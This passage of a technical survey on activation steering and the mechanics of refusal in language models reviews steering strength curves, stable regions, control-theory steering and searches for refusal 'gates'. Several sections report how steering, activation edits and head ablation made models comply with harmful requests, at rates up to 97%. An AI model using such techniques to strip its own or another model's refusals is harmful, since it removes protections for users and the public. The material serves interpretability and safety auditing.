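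Overall, Khan and colleagues' phrase list missed 42.5% of the refusals that a second judge identified, mostly polite ones without a stock phrase. The list and the judge agreed on 60% of replies at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20, where many replies were just repetition. This drop is in the expected direction, but there were only about 20 replies at each strength.

Bas and Novak scored the target trait, coherence and relevance separately. As steering strength increased, the trait score rose and then fell, much like refusals in Qwen3, but coherence and relevance fell throughout, so the text was already getting worse before the trait peaked. Scores for a minority of traits, mostly formatting habits, kept improving at higher strengths, perhaps because text can be double-spaced even when it no longer makes sense.

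In the eleven-direction curves for Gemma, the refusal rate never collapses, even at strength 100. Either that strength is still too low to make the model's text incoherent, or the WildGuard classifier counts incoherent text as refusal. The first explanation seems more likely because the sample replies in that paper are repetitive but readable.

### Why one slope doesn't fit

The rise, the plateau and the breakdown have different causes. During the rise, the added vector changes which of two coherent replies the model gives. The refusal rate may rise because the log-odds of refusal climb steadily, or because prompts cross thresholds one after another.

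The plateau may occur simply because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%, or it may come from normalisation inside the model. Pinto summarises a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2026) that, in a simplified model, very strong steering pushes the logits towards the same limit for every prompt. Near that limit, the user's prompt hardly affects the output.

Breakdown means the model can no longer write at all. Pinto cites another theorem from the same work that, under its assumptions, gives steering no first-order effect on the model's prediction loss. The loss instead grows with the square of the steering strength. Doubling a small steering strength would then quadruple the increase in loss, while a linear approximation at zero strength would predict no increase.

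A single fitted line can't show how the effect of steering varies with strength. For the general safety direction in Gemma, the best-fitting line through the four points predicts 79% over-refusal at strength 60, where the measured rate was 99%. At strength 100 it predicts an impossible 112%. If the refusal rate rises from zero to 90% and falls back symmetrically, the fitted slope is zero even though steering had a large effect.

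Using log-odds avoids the ceiling problem, but the shape of the curve is still uncertain. The log-odds of that over-refusal rate rise by 0.07 per unit of strength between strengths 10 and 30, and by 0.14 between 30 and 60. This apparent acceleration could be mostly sampling error, because with 100 prompts a measured 99% is compatible with a true rate of 95%, which would lower the second figure to 0.09. The Gemma average is therefore compatible with both a straight line in log-odds and a spread of thresholds.

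### How hard each feature needs pushing

For each feature, Khan and colleagues recorded the smallest of eight strengths that raised refusal by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features raised refusal by that much, nearly all at strengths of 2, 3 or 5. The share of features that did not do so at any strength ranged from zero in Llama-3.1-8B to 46% at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B.

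None of the 100 features reached the target at strength 1 or below. A linear effect would give the same result, because a feature that adds ten points at strength 2 would add only five at strength 1. This result therefore doesn't establish a dead zone at low strengths.

If refusal rose in proportion to steering strength, the features with the largest effect at strength 1 would need the least strength to raise the refusal rate by ten points, and the rank correlation between that effect and the strength needed would be close to −1. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, it was −0.34. Noise explains some of this, since changes of wording alone moved the refusal rate by three or four points and the tested strengths were far apart. Still, a feature's effect at low strength was a poor guide to its effect at higher strength, and first-order estimates rely on that extrapolation.

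The geometry of the autoencoder predicted the required strength slightly better. Features whose directions lay close to many others needed less strength (correlation −0.44). Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. In Qwen3-8B, however, geometry didn't predict how much strength the responsive features needed.

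They also argue that the features which never reached the target at layer 36 do respond to steering, because refusals dropped sharply at strength −20. That may be true, but refusals counted with a phrase list would also drop sharply if the text had become incoherent. Some of these features may need stronger steering, and others may make the text incoherent before they can add ten points to the refusal rate.

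### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Pinto took steering vectors calibrated in ordinary chat and applied them to the same models working as agents, with tool descriptions, tool results and several turns of text. Earlier work had summarised this transfer as a gain, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto instead fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting. The curve's plateau gives the maximum effect, and its midpoint gives the steering strength needed for half that effect.

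The midpoints differed between the chat and agent settings, but the plateaus differed by at most 0.013 in the six cases that passed Pinto's checks. For a vector that suppresses refusal, the midpoint fell from 17.0 in chat to 6.2 in the agent setting in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.9 to 12.4 in OLMo-2-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, which was steered to induce the target behaviour rather than suppress it, the midpoint rose from 4.8 to 5.9, though this difference is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule about which strengths to include.

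A gain (the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat) measured at one strength can't show this, because the gain changes with strength. The OLMo vector had 3.9 times as much effect in the agent as in chat at one strength, but only 0.6 times as much at another. In all five cases that Pinto examined this way, the gain was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Near the agent's midpoint, the chat curve may have barely started to rise, but far beyond both midpoints the two effects are almost equal.

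When a steering vector suppresses refusal, the refusal rate stops falling at zero, however often the model refused before steering. Pinto therefore doesn't conclude from the matching plateaus that steering can have an equally large effect in both settings.

The S-curve fit failed in one case, where OLMo-2-7B was steered to induce the behaviour as an agent. The response was 0.995 at strength 30 and −0.005 at strength 43, where only 1% of outputs were coherent. The fitted curve fell instead of rising, with its midpoint at 37, a strength that Pinto never ran. The fit implied that the agent needed about 20 more units of steering strength than chat, but the measured curve crossed one half 3.6 units earlier for the agent than for chat. Pinto excluded the case, which had been the largest positive shift in the study.

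A steering strength chosen in chat may therefore be much too weak or too strong when the same model runs as an agent, so an auditor has to repeat the sweep there.

### Recovery partway through a reply

A refusal rate is based on one label per reply, but a steered model can change its answer partway through. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while steered towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. This model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of its replies, and four smaller models did so in under 1% of theirs. Without steering, no such restarts occurred in 7,892 replies.

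These recoveries were most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering leaves the model unable to write a coherent correction. The curve therefore peaks even though the steering never reverses direction.

This study's first attempts split into on-topic and derailed clusters, which looks more like a switch than any other result here. The split doesn't show that any one prompt has a sharp threshold, because the scores come from many prompts and repeated samples. The two clusters could reflect easy and hard prompts, or an early mistake that shaped the rest of the reply.

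The model didn't need to detect the steering to restart. An unsteered copy given off-topic text corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, text following a natural correction scored 54.5 out of 100, compared with 30.4 for text following an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 for text with no such passage. The wording of the correction may account for the difference, or something inside the model may be counteracting the steering.

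This study did not steer refusal. If refusal worked the same way, a model steered into complying might start to help and then decline, and a score based on the first token would miss the later refusal.

### Why steering fails on some prompts

Averages also hide prompts on which steering does nothing or backfires. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

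A steering vector is an average of the differences in activations between paired examples. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where these differences pointed in similar directions and where examples with and without the behaviour separated more clearly along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a linear direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour.

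We can't tell from these correlations which failures come from directional disagreement and which come from thresholds, because both predictors describe where activations lie and neither measures how the response changes with strength. If steering has no effect, either could be the cause. But a threshold doesn't naturally explain why steering would have the opposite effect, so backfiring suggests that the direction is wrong for that question.

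If one steering vector shifts the log-odds by different amounts on different prompts, there is some non-linearity between the steered layer and the log-odds, because a fully linear path would shift every prompt equally. Each prompt could still respond linearly to steering strength, with its own slope, in which case a first-order estimate made separately for each prompt would be accurate. To find the share of failures due to thresholds, researchers would have to steer each question at many strengths and count the apparent failures that suddenly respond to stronger steering while the text is still coherent.

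## Stable regions and local linearity in activation space

Thresholds could explain why a steering vector does nothing on some prompts, but general research on activation space gives conflicting evidence about how common thresholds are. In 2024, researchers found large regions of activation space where a model's output hardly changes, separated by sharp boundaries. In 2026, a group applying control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on target, found that transformer layers behave almost linearly and used this near-linearity to steer refusal.

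### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) first proposed the idea for GPT-2, predicting that the activations a model actually produces sit on "activation plateaus", where small changes barely affect the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) then tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and called the plateaus stable regions.

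Let A and B be the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. To move gradually from A to B, the researchers replace A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they run the remaining layers on the first prompt and measure how far the activation after the last layer has moved from its original value. They then divide each distance by the distance at α = 1. If the distance were proportional to α, plotting these ratios against α would give a straight line.

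In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues moved between the activations for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". The curve was flat, jumped, then flattened again. The logit difference between the two most likely next words followed a similar curve, so the jump came from inside the network rather than from the softmax or token choice. Moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave nearly a straight line, which they take to mean that similar prompts share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

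They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and got steeper with more training and in larger models. A median curve can also steepen because the individual jumps line up at the same α, so they measured each curve's maximum slope separately, and the median of those slopes rose too. They saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

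*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines the plateau around an activation as the connected set of points whose outputs lie within some distance r of that activation's output. Every continuous network has plateaus by this definition, including a perfectly linear one, so a plateau alone isn't evidence of non-linearity. The evidence for switching in trained models is that the slope is small inside the plateau and large at its edge.

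A boundary between stable regions involves changes in many neurons. In a network whose neurons are each either off or linear, activation space divides into small cells called polytopes. The network is exactly linear within a cell, and crossing into the next cell switches one neuron and usually changes the slope very little. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 neurons in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had switched between the start and the end of a path. Hundreds or thousands had switched, although the output typically jumped only once.

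A jump occurs only when many neurons switch at about the same place, some raising the slope and others lowering it again soon afterwards. If the slope is 25 between α = 0.48 and α = 0.52 and 0 elsewhere, the output rises by 1 over 4% of the path. The same switches spread evenly along the path would give a gentle curve. Each neuron's effect can therefore be small and easy to estimate even when the neurons' joint effect is a jump.

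### How small bends add up

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large, an old model with 36 layers. They recorded the activations after every layer along the path and found that each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper, so no single layer was responsible. Early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

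A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Let t be a point's position on the path from A to B, and suppose each layer changes it to t + 0.2·t(1 − t)(2t − 1). This moves the point by less than 0.02, and the slope of the layer is always between 0.8 and 1.1, so each layer is close to linear. Over 30 layers, however, the slopes multiply:

| Starting position | Final position | Slope through all 30 layers |
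|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

A first-order estimate at A predicts that moving to B will change the output by 0.001, but the true change is 1.

To find what causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLPs at their average over the path. Freezing attention made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without normalisation. At the boundary, the MLPs' slopes peaked and more neurons switched per unit of movement.

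AtP* recomputes only the attention weights exactly, so it wouldn't correct the error at a boundary like this. But attention may matter more for refusal, because a harmful request can differ from a harmless one at many positions, whereas these paths changed only the last token.

### Refusing and complying prompts

None of these experiments moved from a prompt the model answers to one it refuses. The closest evidence is the map of Llama 3 8B's activations along the refusal direction, which shows a second basin at many token positions.

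*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds regions of activation space that contain only harmful prompts and averages the activations in each. It then edits an activation by replacing the part that lies in the span of these averages with the corresponding part of an average benign activation. This made Gemma-2-2B comply with 88% of 32 harmful prompts and Llama-3.1-8B with 91%. Removing that part without replacing it gave compliance rates of only 0% and 34%, which supports the warning by Marshall and colleagues that zero is not a neutral value.

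Unlike stable regions, these regions are defined by which prompts fall inside them, not by whether the output stays roughly constant there. The edit was also applied at only one size, so the results don't show whether compliance would rise gradually or suddenly as the edit grew.

A direct test would interpolate between the activations for matched harmful and harmless requests and plot the refusal log-odds. Copying Janiak and colleagues' method exactly wouldn't work well. After one layer, the activation at the last position mostly reflects the last token, which in a chat prompt is usually the same formatting marker for every request. Researchers would have to interpolate all positions together or start from a later layer. In Qwen2-1.5B, starting after the seventh layer gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

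A steered activation may not match any real prompt. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Nonaka, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found weaker plateaus around artificial activations than around real ones. A path between two real prompts could therefore have a sharper boundary than a path along a steering vector.

### Steering with measured slopes

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, make the strongest case for linearity. They studied each layer's Jacobian, a matrix of how fast each number in the layer's output changes with each number in its input. If a layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every prompt.

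They compared Jacobians by their strongest output directions. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into input directions, output directions and the strength with which it carries each input direction to its output direction. The similarity score is

‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ(U₂Σ₂)‖ / (‖Σ₁‖·‖Σ₂‖),

where U holds the strongest output directions of each Jacobian and Σ their strengths. The norm on top is the sum of singular values, and those below are the square roots of the summed squares. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each Jacobian had just one strong direction, the score would be the size of the cosine between the two.

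In Gemma-2-2B, the score for 50 prompts on assorted topics reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on related topics, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. With a single strong direction, a score of 0.8 would correspond to an angle of 37 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees. The Jacobians are clearly related, but 0.5 is far below the score a shared linear map would give. Llama and Qwen models also showed substantial similarity across prompts.

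Some similarity is expected, since every layer adds its output to a copy of its input. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, took a related approach, using linear maps to predict activations several layers later. They found evidence of linear transport and estimated how much of the residual stream is involved.

Skifstad and colleagues used the similarity to build a controller. They calculate the Jacobians once, at the average activation for the desired behaviour, and use them to work out how strongly to correct each layer, balancing the remaining error against the size of the corrections. While the model runs, the controller measures the activation's component along a chosen direction and adds a correction proportional to its gap from a target.

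They also derived an error bound. If eₖ is the activation's deviation from the planned path at layer k, then

eₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ)eₖ + rₖ − εₖ.

Here A is the Jacobian, K is the correction, r is the error from treating the layer as linear, and ε arises because the average path isn't one the model would follow by itself. The size of r is at most ½L‖e‖², where L limits how fast the Jacobian changes, as in the Taylor error for attribution. The final bound sums these errors after the later layers have shrunk or amplified them.

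In Gemma-2-2B, ten controlled runs stayed within the bound at every layer. This test wasn't very demanding, because the researchers estimated L from the largest errors in runs of the same kind. On jailbreak prompts, the linearisation errors grew and the bound loosened, but the controller still tracked its target. A steep boundary would make L very large, so the bound could be correct but too loose to be useful.

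### Why feedback matters

Feedback can make a poor linear prediction good enough for control. Suppose each layer amplifies the existing deviation by 20% and the linear model adds a new error of 0.1. After 20 layers without correction, the deviation is 18.7. If a feedback controller instead halves the existing deviation at each layer, the deviation levels off near 0.2, even though the linear model is no more accurate.

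Unlike feedback control, attribution patching does not correct errors as they accumulate. Successful feedback control is therefore weak evidence that a first-order estimate of the same change would be accurate.

Steering with the controller cut toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2.5-32B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 83% to 75%.

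For refusal, Skifstad and colleagues also tested a simpler feedback controller with the same targets but no Jacobians. These are the percentages of 104 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, according to a trained classifier:

| Model | No steering | Feedback without Jacobians | With Jacobians, last token | With Jacobians, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 84 | 86 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 80 | 71 | 91 |
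| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 88 | 86 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 16 | 14 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 65 | 69 | 97 |

The simpler controller did better than the last-token version in three of the five models, so the Jacobians seem to have contributed little there. Steering every token position made a much bigger difference, especially in Gemma. The refusal results are good evidence that feedback can control refusal, but they provide little evidence about whether refusal responds linearly.

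All three controllers nearly eliminated stock-phrase refusals, even in Gemma. But with the last-token version, Gemma gave harmful help only 14% of the time, and in most of the other cases it neither refused nor did what the user had asked. Refusing and complying are therefore not simply two ends of one scale in these experiments.

### How both findings can hold

The similarity score does not measure how steep a layer is. If one Jacobian is exactly 100 times another, their score is 1, because dividing by the total strengths cancels the difference. The score therefore misses the change at the edge of a stable region, where the slope goes from small to large in the same direction. In the 30-layer example, every pair of slopes at a given layer has a score of 1, although the layers together act as a switch.

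The score also leaves out the input directions, so two layers could write to the same output direction in response to completely different inputs and still score 1. To predict what a particular push will do, researchers would need to compare the changes that the Jacobians predict for it, including their size and sign.

The choice of sample also affects the chance of finding a boundary. Skifstad and colleagues measured Jacobians at activations from real prompts, and these activations would mostly sit inside stable regions if the 2024 picture is right. Even 50 points chosen at random along one path would have a 36% chance of missing a boundary that occupied 2% of it. Averaging the slopes would make a narrow boundary even harder to detect.

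Inside a stable region, a linear approximation can be accurate simply because it predicts almost no change from a small push and almost none occurs. This may partly explain the near-straight curves for similar prompts. Those curves are divided by the final distance, so they don't show how much the output moved.

Differences between models could explain some of the disagreement. The main similarity figures come from Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma was the exception in the work on stable regions. But Skifstad and colleagues also found related Jacobians in Llama and Qwen, so model differences can't explain all of it. Measuring both the Jacobians and the output along the same paths in the same model would resolve more of the disagreement than either method has alone.

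### Exact at one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses "locally linear" in a different sense. For a given prompt, Golden constructs a set of matrices that multiply the input token vectors to reproduce the model's final activation. The relative error is about one in a million in models from several families.

The method runs the model on the prompt and records the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the non-linear part of each neuron's activation function. It then holds these fixed. The remaining operations are multiplication and addition, so the whole computation can be written as matrices.

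A neuron with the activation function x·sigmoid(x) outputs 1.762 at x = 2. Freezing the sigmoid at its value there, 0.881, gives the linear rule 0.881x, which is exact at x = 2. Raising x to 2.1 increases the true output by 0.109, but the frozen rule predicts an increase of 0.088, 19% too small. The function's slope at x = 2 predicts 0.109. At x = −1, the frozen rule gives −0.881, while the true value is −0.269.

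The frozen rule is therefore exact at its own input but less accurate than an ordinary gradient close by. Golden notes that the matrices will be "extremely different" even a short distance away. Exactness at one input is also easy to achieve in principle, because for any non-zero input vector and any output vector, infinitely many matrices map the first to the second.

Golden's matrices still describe what the model did on that prompt. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". But if a refusal depends on a switch, the matrices hold that switch in its current position, so an auditor can't use them to predict what would happen if it moved.

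### Sensitive layers and failed steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured sensitivity by adding ten random pushes to an activation, each 1% of its length. Sensitivity is the average change in the logits divided by the size of the push. In Gemma-2-2B, steering worked less well where sensitivity was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across 26 layers and five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and geography.

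Random pushes measure a layer's sensitivity in every direction, so a layer may be highly sensitive and still be hard to steer toward the particular change a researcher wants. Among prompts where steering failed, Billa assigned 10% to 27% to a "chaotic" group with high sensitivity and unusual activations. A larger group, 30% to 90%, had activations that pointed away from the steering direction, which is a separate problem from high sensitivity.

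The correlation doesn't show that non-linearity caused the failures. High sensitivity means a steep slope, which a perfectly linear model can also have. Layer depth may also explain part of the result. In Gemma, sensitivity on arithmetic fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, while steering generally worked better in later layers. When Billa corrected for depth in testing another predictor, that predictor's correlation dropped from 0.78 to 0.51, but Billa reported no such correction for sensitivity.

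Billa's measure of sensitivity could itself create a link between sensitivity and depth. Activations usually get longer in later layers, so a push of the same absolute size turns them by a smaller angle. Because normalisation removes most of the effect of length, measured sensitivity then falls even if later layers respond just as strongly to a given change of direction. This may also explain why early layers can look sensitive on this measure even though plateaus are flattest when the interpolation starts early.

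Billa also ran a small refusal test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Subtracting half the refusal direction at layer 0 left the sample replies unchanged, while doing so at layer 13 made the model comply with requests such as how to shoplift. The failure at layer 0 could be due to a flat region, since the change had to pass through every later layer. It could also be due to a poor choice of vector, since the direction separated harmful from benign prompts with 65% accuracy at layer 0, compared with 100% at layer 13. Testing a better direction at layer 0, at several strengths, would help to distinguish these explanations.

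## Gates and backup components that attribution can miss

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the sharp boundaries in GPT-2 Large to small bends in every layer, so no single layer of that model acts as the switch. Refusal could be different. Post-training teaches a model a new response to content it can often already recognise, and a few components might provide most of the connection between recognition and response. An auditor would want to find those components, but some common methods are bad at this.

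### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting markers. They chose these positions because deleting the markers made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

The most informative prompts were the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other accepted requests. So the first position mostly encodes harmfulness, and the second mostly encodes whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the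 harmfulness and refusal directions.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The test is weak evidence for this because "No" is also a typical refusal word. With the refusal direction added, the model also answered "No" for a request about making a bomb, so the direction may favour that word regardless of the model's judgement. But the two directions push the answer in opposite ways, which is good evidence that they are different.

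Something must therefore turn recognised harm into refusal. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary of their work, suggests using circuit analysis to find out what does this.

### Four ways to look for a gate

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched for attention heads that make this connection. The prompts come in pairs, a sensitive one and a matched control, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the same question about the Berlin Wall. Frank used four methods:

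1. **Direct logit attribution** measures how much a head's own output favours refusal tokens over the first token of an ordinary answer. The final activation is a sum of outputs, so each head's share is Λ(x)·(u_R − u_a). Here x is the head's output, Λ applies the final normalisation at its actual scale, u_R is the average of the vectors that produce the refusal tokens' logits, and u_a is the vector for the answer token. The score is this share on the sensitive prompt minus the share on the control.
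2. Directional intervention changes a head's activation z to z − 5(z·q)q, where q is the head's version of the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. This is directional ablation with an extra factor of 5, which reverses the component along q and makes it four times as large.
3. Activation interchange swaps one head's activation between the two prompts, in both directions.
4. Knockout sets a head's output to zero and repeats the direct attribution for later heads.

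The second and third methods use the same score. Frank measures the loss on the model's ordinary reply to the control prompt; a more probable reply has a lower loss. The gap is how much higher this loss is after the sensitive prompt than after the control. A head's necessity is the share of the gap that closes when its activation in the sensitive run is replaced with its activation from the control run. Its sufficiency is the share that appears when the replacement is made in the other direction. A gate should have both, and removing it should weaken later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers.

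### A small effect with a clear signature

In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate is head 17 in layer 17. Direct logit attribution ranked it 149th of 1,152 heads on the first 24 pairs and 292nd on a larger set of 120. Directional intervention ranked it sixth. When Frank ran the interchange test on the top ten heads from the directional ranking, this head had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency. It attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on controls.

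| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effect in Qwen is almost certainly real, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs produced one as strong. But it is small, and a stronger gate could be among the 1,142 heads Frank didn't swap. Swapping every head in both directions on 120 pairs would take about 40 minutes at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for exact patches on Qwen3-8B, or somewhat longer because this score covers several tokens.

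The knockout results are also modest. On 20 pairs, removing the candidate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, whereas removing a true on-off switch should have silenced them. The average was 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths, and the most disruptive of those reached 7.7%. For two of the five weakened heads in Qwen, the confidence interval barely excludes zero, and the sixth head got stronger.

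Frank agrees, describing the gate as "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism". The Qwen results also call for caution because the prompts were political questions, and the model refused few of them outright. An automated check counted 9 refusals in 120 replies, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. Most of the gap therefore reflects the difference between an ordinary answer and an evasive or slanted one.

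Frank also screened nine other models with up to 72 billion parameters, without the knockout test. The chosen heads' necessity ranged from 1.0% to 4.7%. In each of four pairs of models from the same family, the strongest directional effect of any single head was weaker in the larger model, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. If that pattern holds for frontier models, auditors will learn less from testing heads one at a time as models grow.

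### What direct attribution leaves out

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output logits. It leaves out the head's effects through later layers, so it can miss a gate even in a linear network.

Suppose a gate's activation s is 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one. The gate adds 0.1s to the refusal log-odds directly, and a later amplifier adds either 5s or, if it saturates, 5·sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)). These are the estimated and true effects of moving s from 1 to 0:

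| Amplifier | True effect | Direct attribution | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −5.1 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Saturating | −5.03 | −0.1 | −0.43 |

A gradient accounts for every path through the later layers, so it is exact in the linear case. It fails only when the amplifier is on a flat part of its curve. Choosing different output tokens doesn't help direct attribution. When Frank tried four versions of the target, the Qwen head still ranked between 277th and 314th.

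None of Frank's four methods uses gradients, so the low ranks in Qwen aren't evidence against attribution patching. Attribution patching might well find this head, because swapping it has a small effect and Zhang and Wang's first-order estimates were usually close for single heads. A researcher could check by taking the gradient of the same loss on the same pairs.

### Removing one head or ten

Frank tested whether removing heads from Phi-4-mini changes its replies to harmful requests. Two people who didn't know which heads were missing labelled 33 replies for each condition, and a third settled their four disagreements.

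| Heads removed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The candidate gate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across layers | 8 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Even if the heads don't back each other up and their effects simply add, removing one could do almost nothing while removing ten does a great deal. Suppose the refusal log-odds start at +6 and each missing head lowers them by 0.7. The model would then refuse 99.5% of the time with one head removed, 92% with five, 75% with seven and 27% with ten. Frank's results are close to this, except that the model still refused 91% of the time without the seven heads in layer 16.

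The 26-head group doesn't fit, because equal effects would have almost eliminated refusal. It may include heads that work against refusal. To find out whether the ten effects add up, Frank would need to measure refusal log-odds for each head separately and for the group.

In Gemma-2-2B, removing all the selected heads only lowered refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. Either the selection left out important components or other components compensated for the removed heads, but refusal counts alone are not enough to determine which.

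### Steering where the content becomes detectable

Frank also steered Qwen3-8B at the layers just before the gate, where its activations begin to separate sensitive questions from controls. The model initially refused all eight Tiananmen questions. As Frank subtracted the direction more strongly, in steps of 5, the refusal rate fell steadily and reached zero by strength 35. Because this rate is an average over prompts, it doesn't show whether individual prompts flipped abruptly.

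When the direction was added to the control questions, the strength needed to produce refusals varied by topic, so one strength can't describe this model's refusal threshold. By strength 50, the model refused 75% of the controls paired with questions about internal party politics and Xinjiang, and 50% of those paired with questions about the Great Firewall. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong, and gave slanted answers instead. The topics may start at different distances from the same threshold or respond to the added direction at different rates. The samples are small, though, and the difference between 75% and 50% is only two prompts.

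### When each part alone scores zero

Some parts of a model look unimportant even under exact tests. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, and the refusal log-odds are −6 + 12·min(1, A + B). Either head alone is enough to make the model refuse, so the two heads form an OR gate.

| Starting point | Change | Exact effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
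| Harmful prompt | Turn off A or B | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt | Turn off both | −12 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt | Turn on A or B | +12 | +12 |
| Harmless prompt | Turn on both | +12 | +24 |

When attribution starts from the harmful prompt, the gradient gives each head a score of zero. An exact patch of each head also gives zero, so the usual check of gradients against exact patches doesn't catch the omission. Starting from the harmless prompt reveals both heads.

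Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work this out for circuits in general. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so it behaves in the opposite way to an OR gate. Turning off one input closes it, but turning on one input, starting from a harmless prompt, does nothing. They therefore recommend patching in both directions. Connections that matter only when turned off belong to AND gates, those that matter only when turned on belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both cases add up. In their analysis, gradient estimates that start from the harmful side find none of an OR gate's inputs. A search that removes components one after another finds one input, because removing one of two inputs makes the other essential. They checked these predictions in a one-layer toy transformer.

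Testing groups of components exactly would also work, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. At 0.009 seconds per patch, testing all 662,976 pairs of heads in Qwen3-8B would take about 100 minutes per prompt, and testing all 254 million groups of three would take 26 days.

A true backup component is even harder to find. Suppose B's activation is zero on both prompts, and B switches on only when the prompt is harmful and A is missing. Patching B from either prompt to the other changes nothing, because its activation is the same on both. The first-order estimate is zero for the same reason, however steep the slope. The researcher can detect B only by removing A first.

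### Dormant refusal features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report features that behave like this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for sets of autoencoder features that, when removed together, make the model comply with a harmful prompt. They began with the features closest to the refusal direction and dropped those that barely affected the probability of the reply starting with "I". Over 861 harmful prompts, this left 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing them made Gemma give harmful answers to 33% of the prompts and Llama to 70%.

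Many of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, had zero activation on the prompts in question. Removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing, but when the researchers removed only the active features, successful jailbreaks fell from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that the inactive features switch on once the active ones are gone, and restore refusal.

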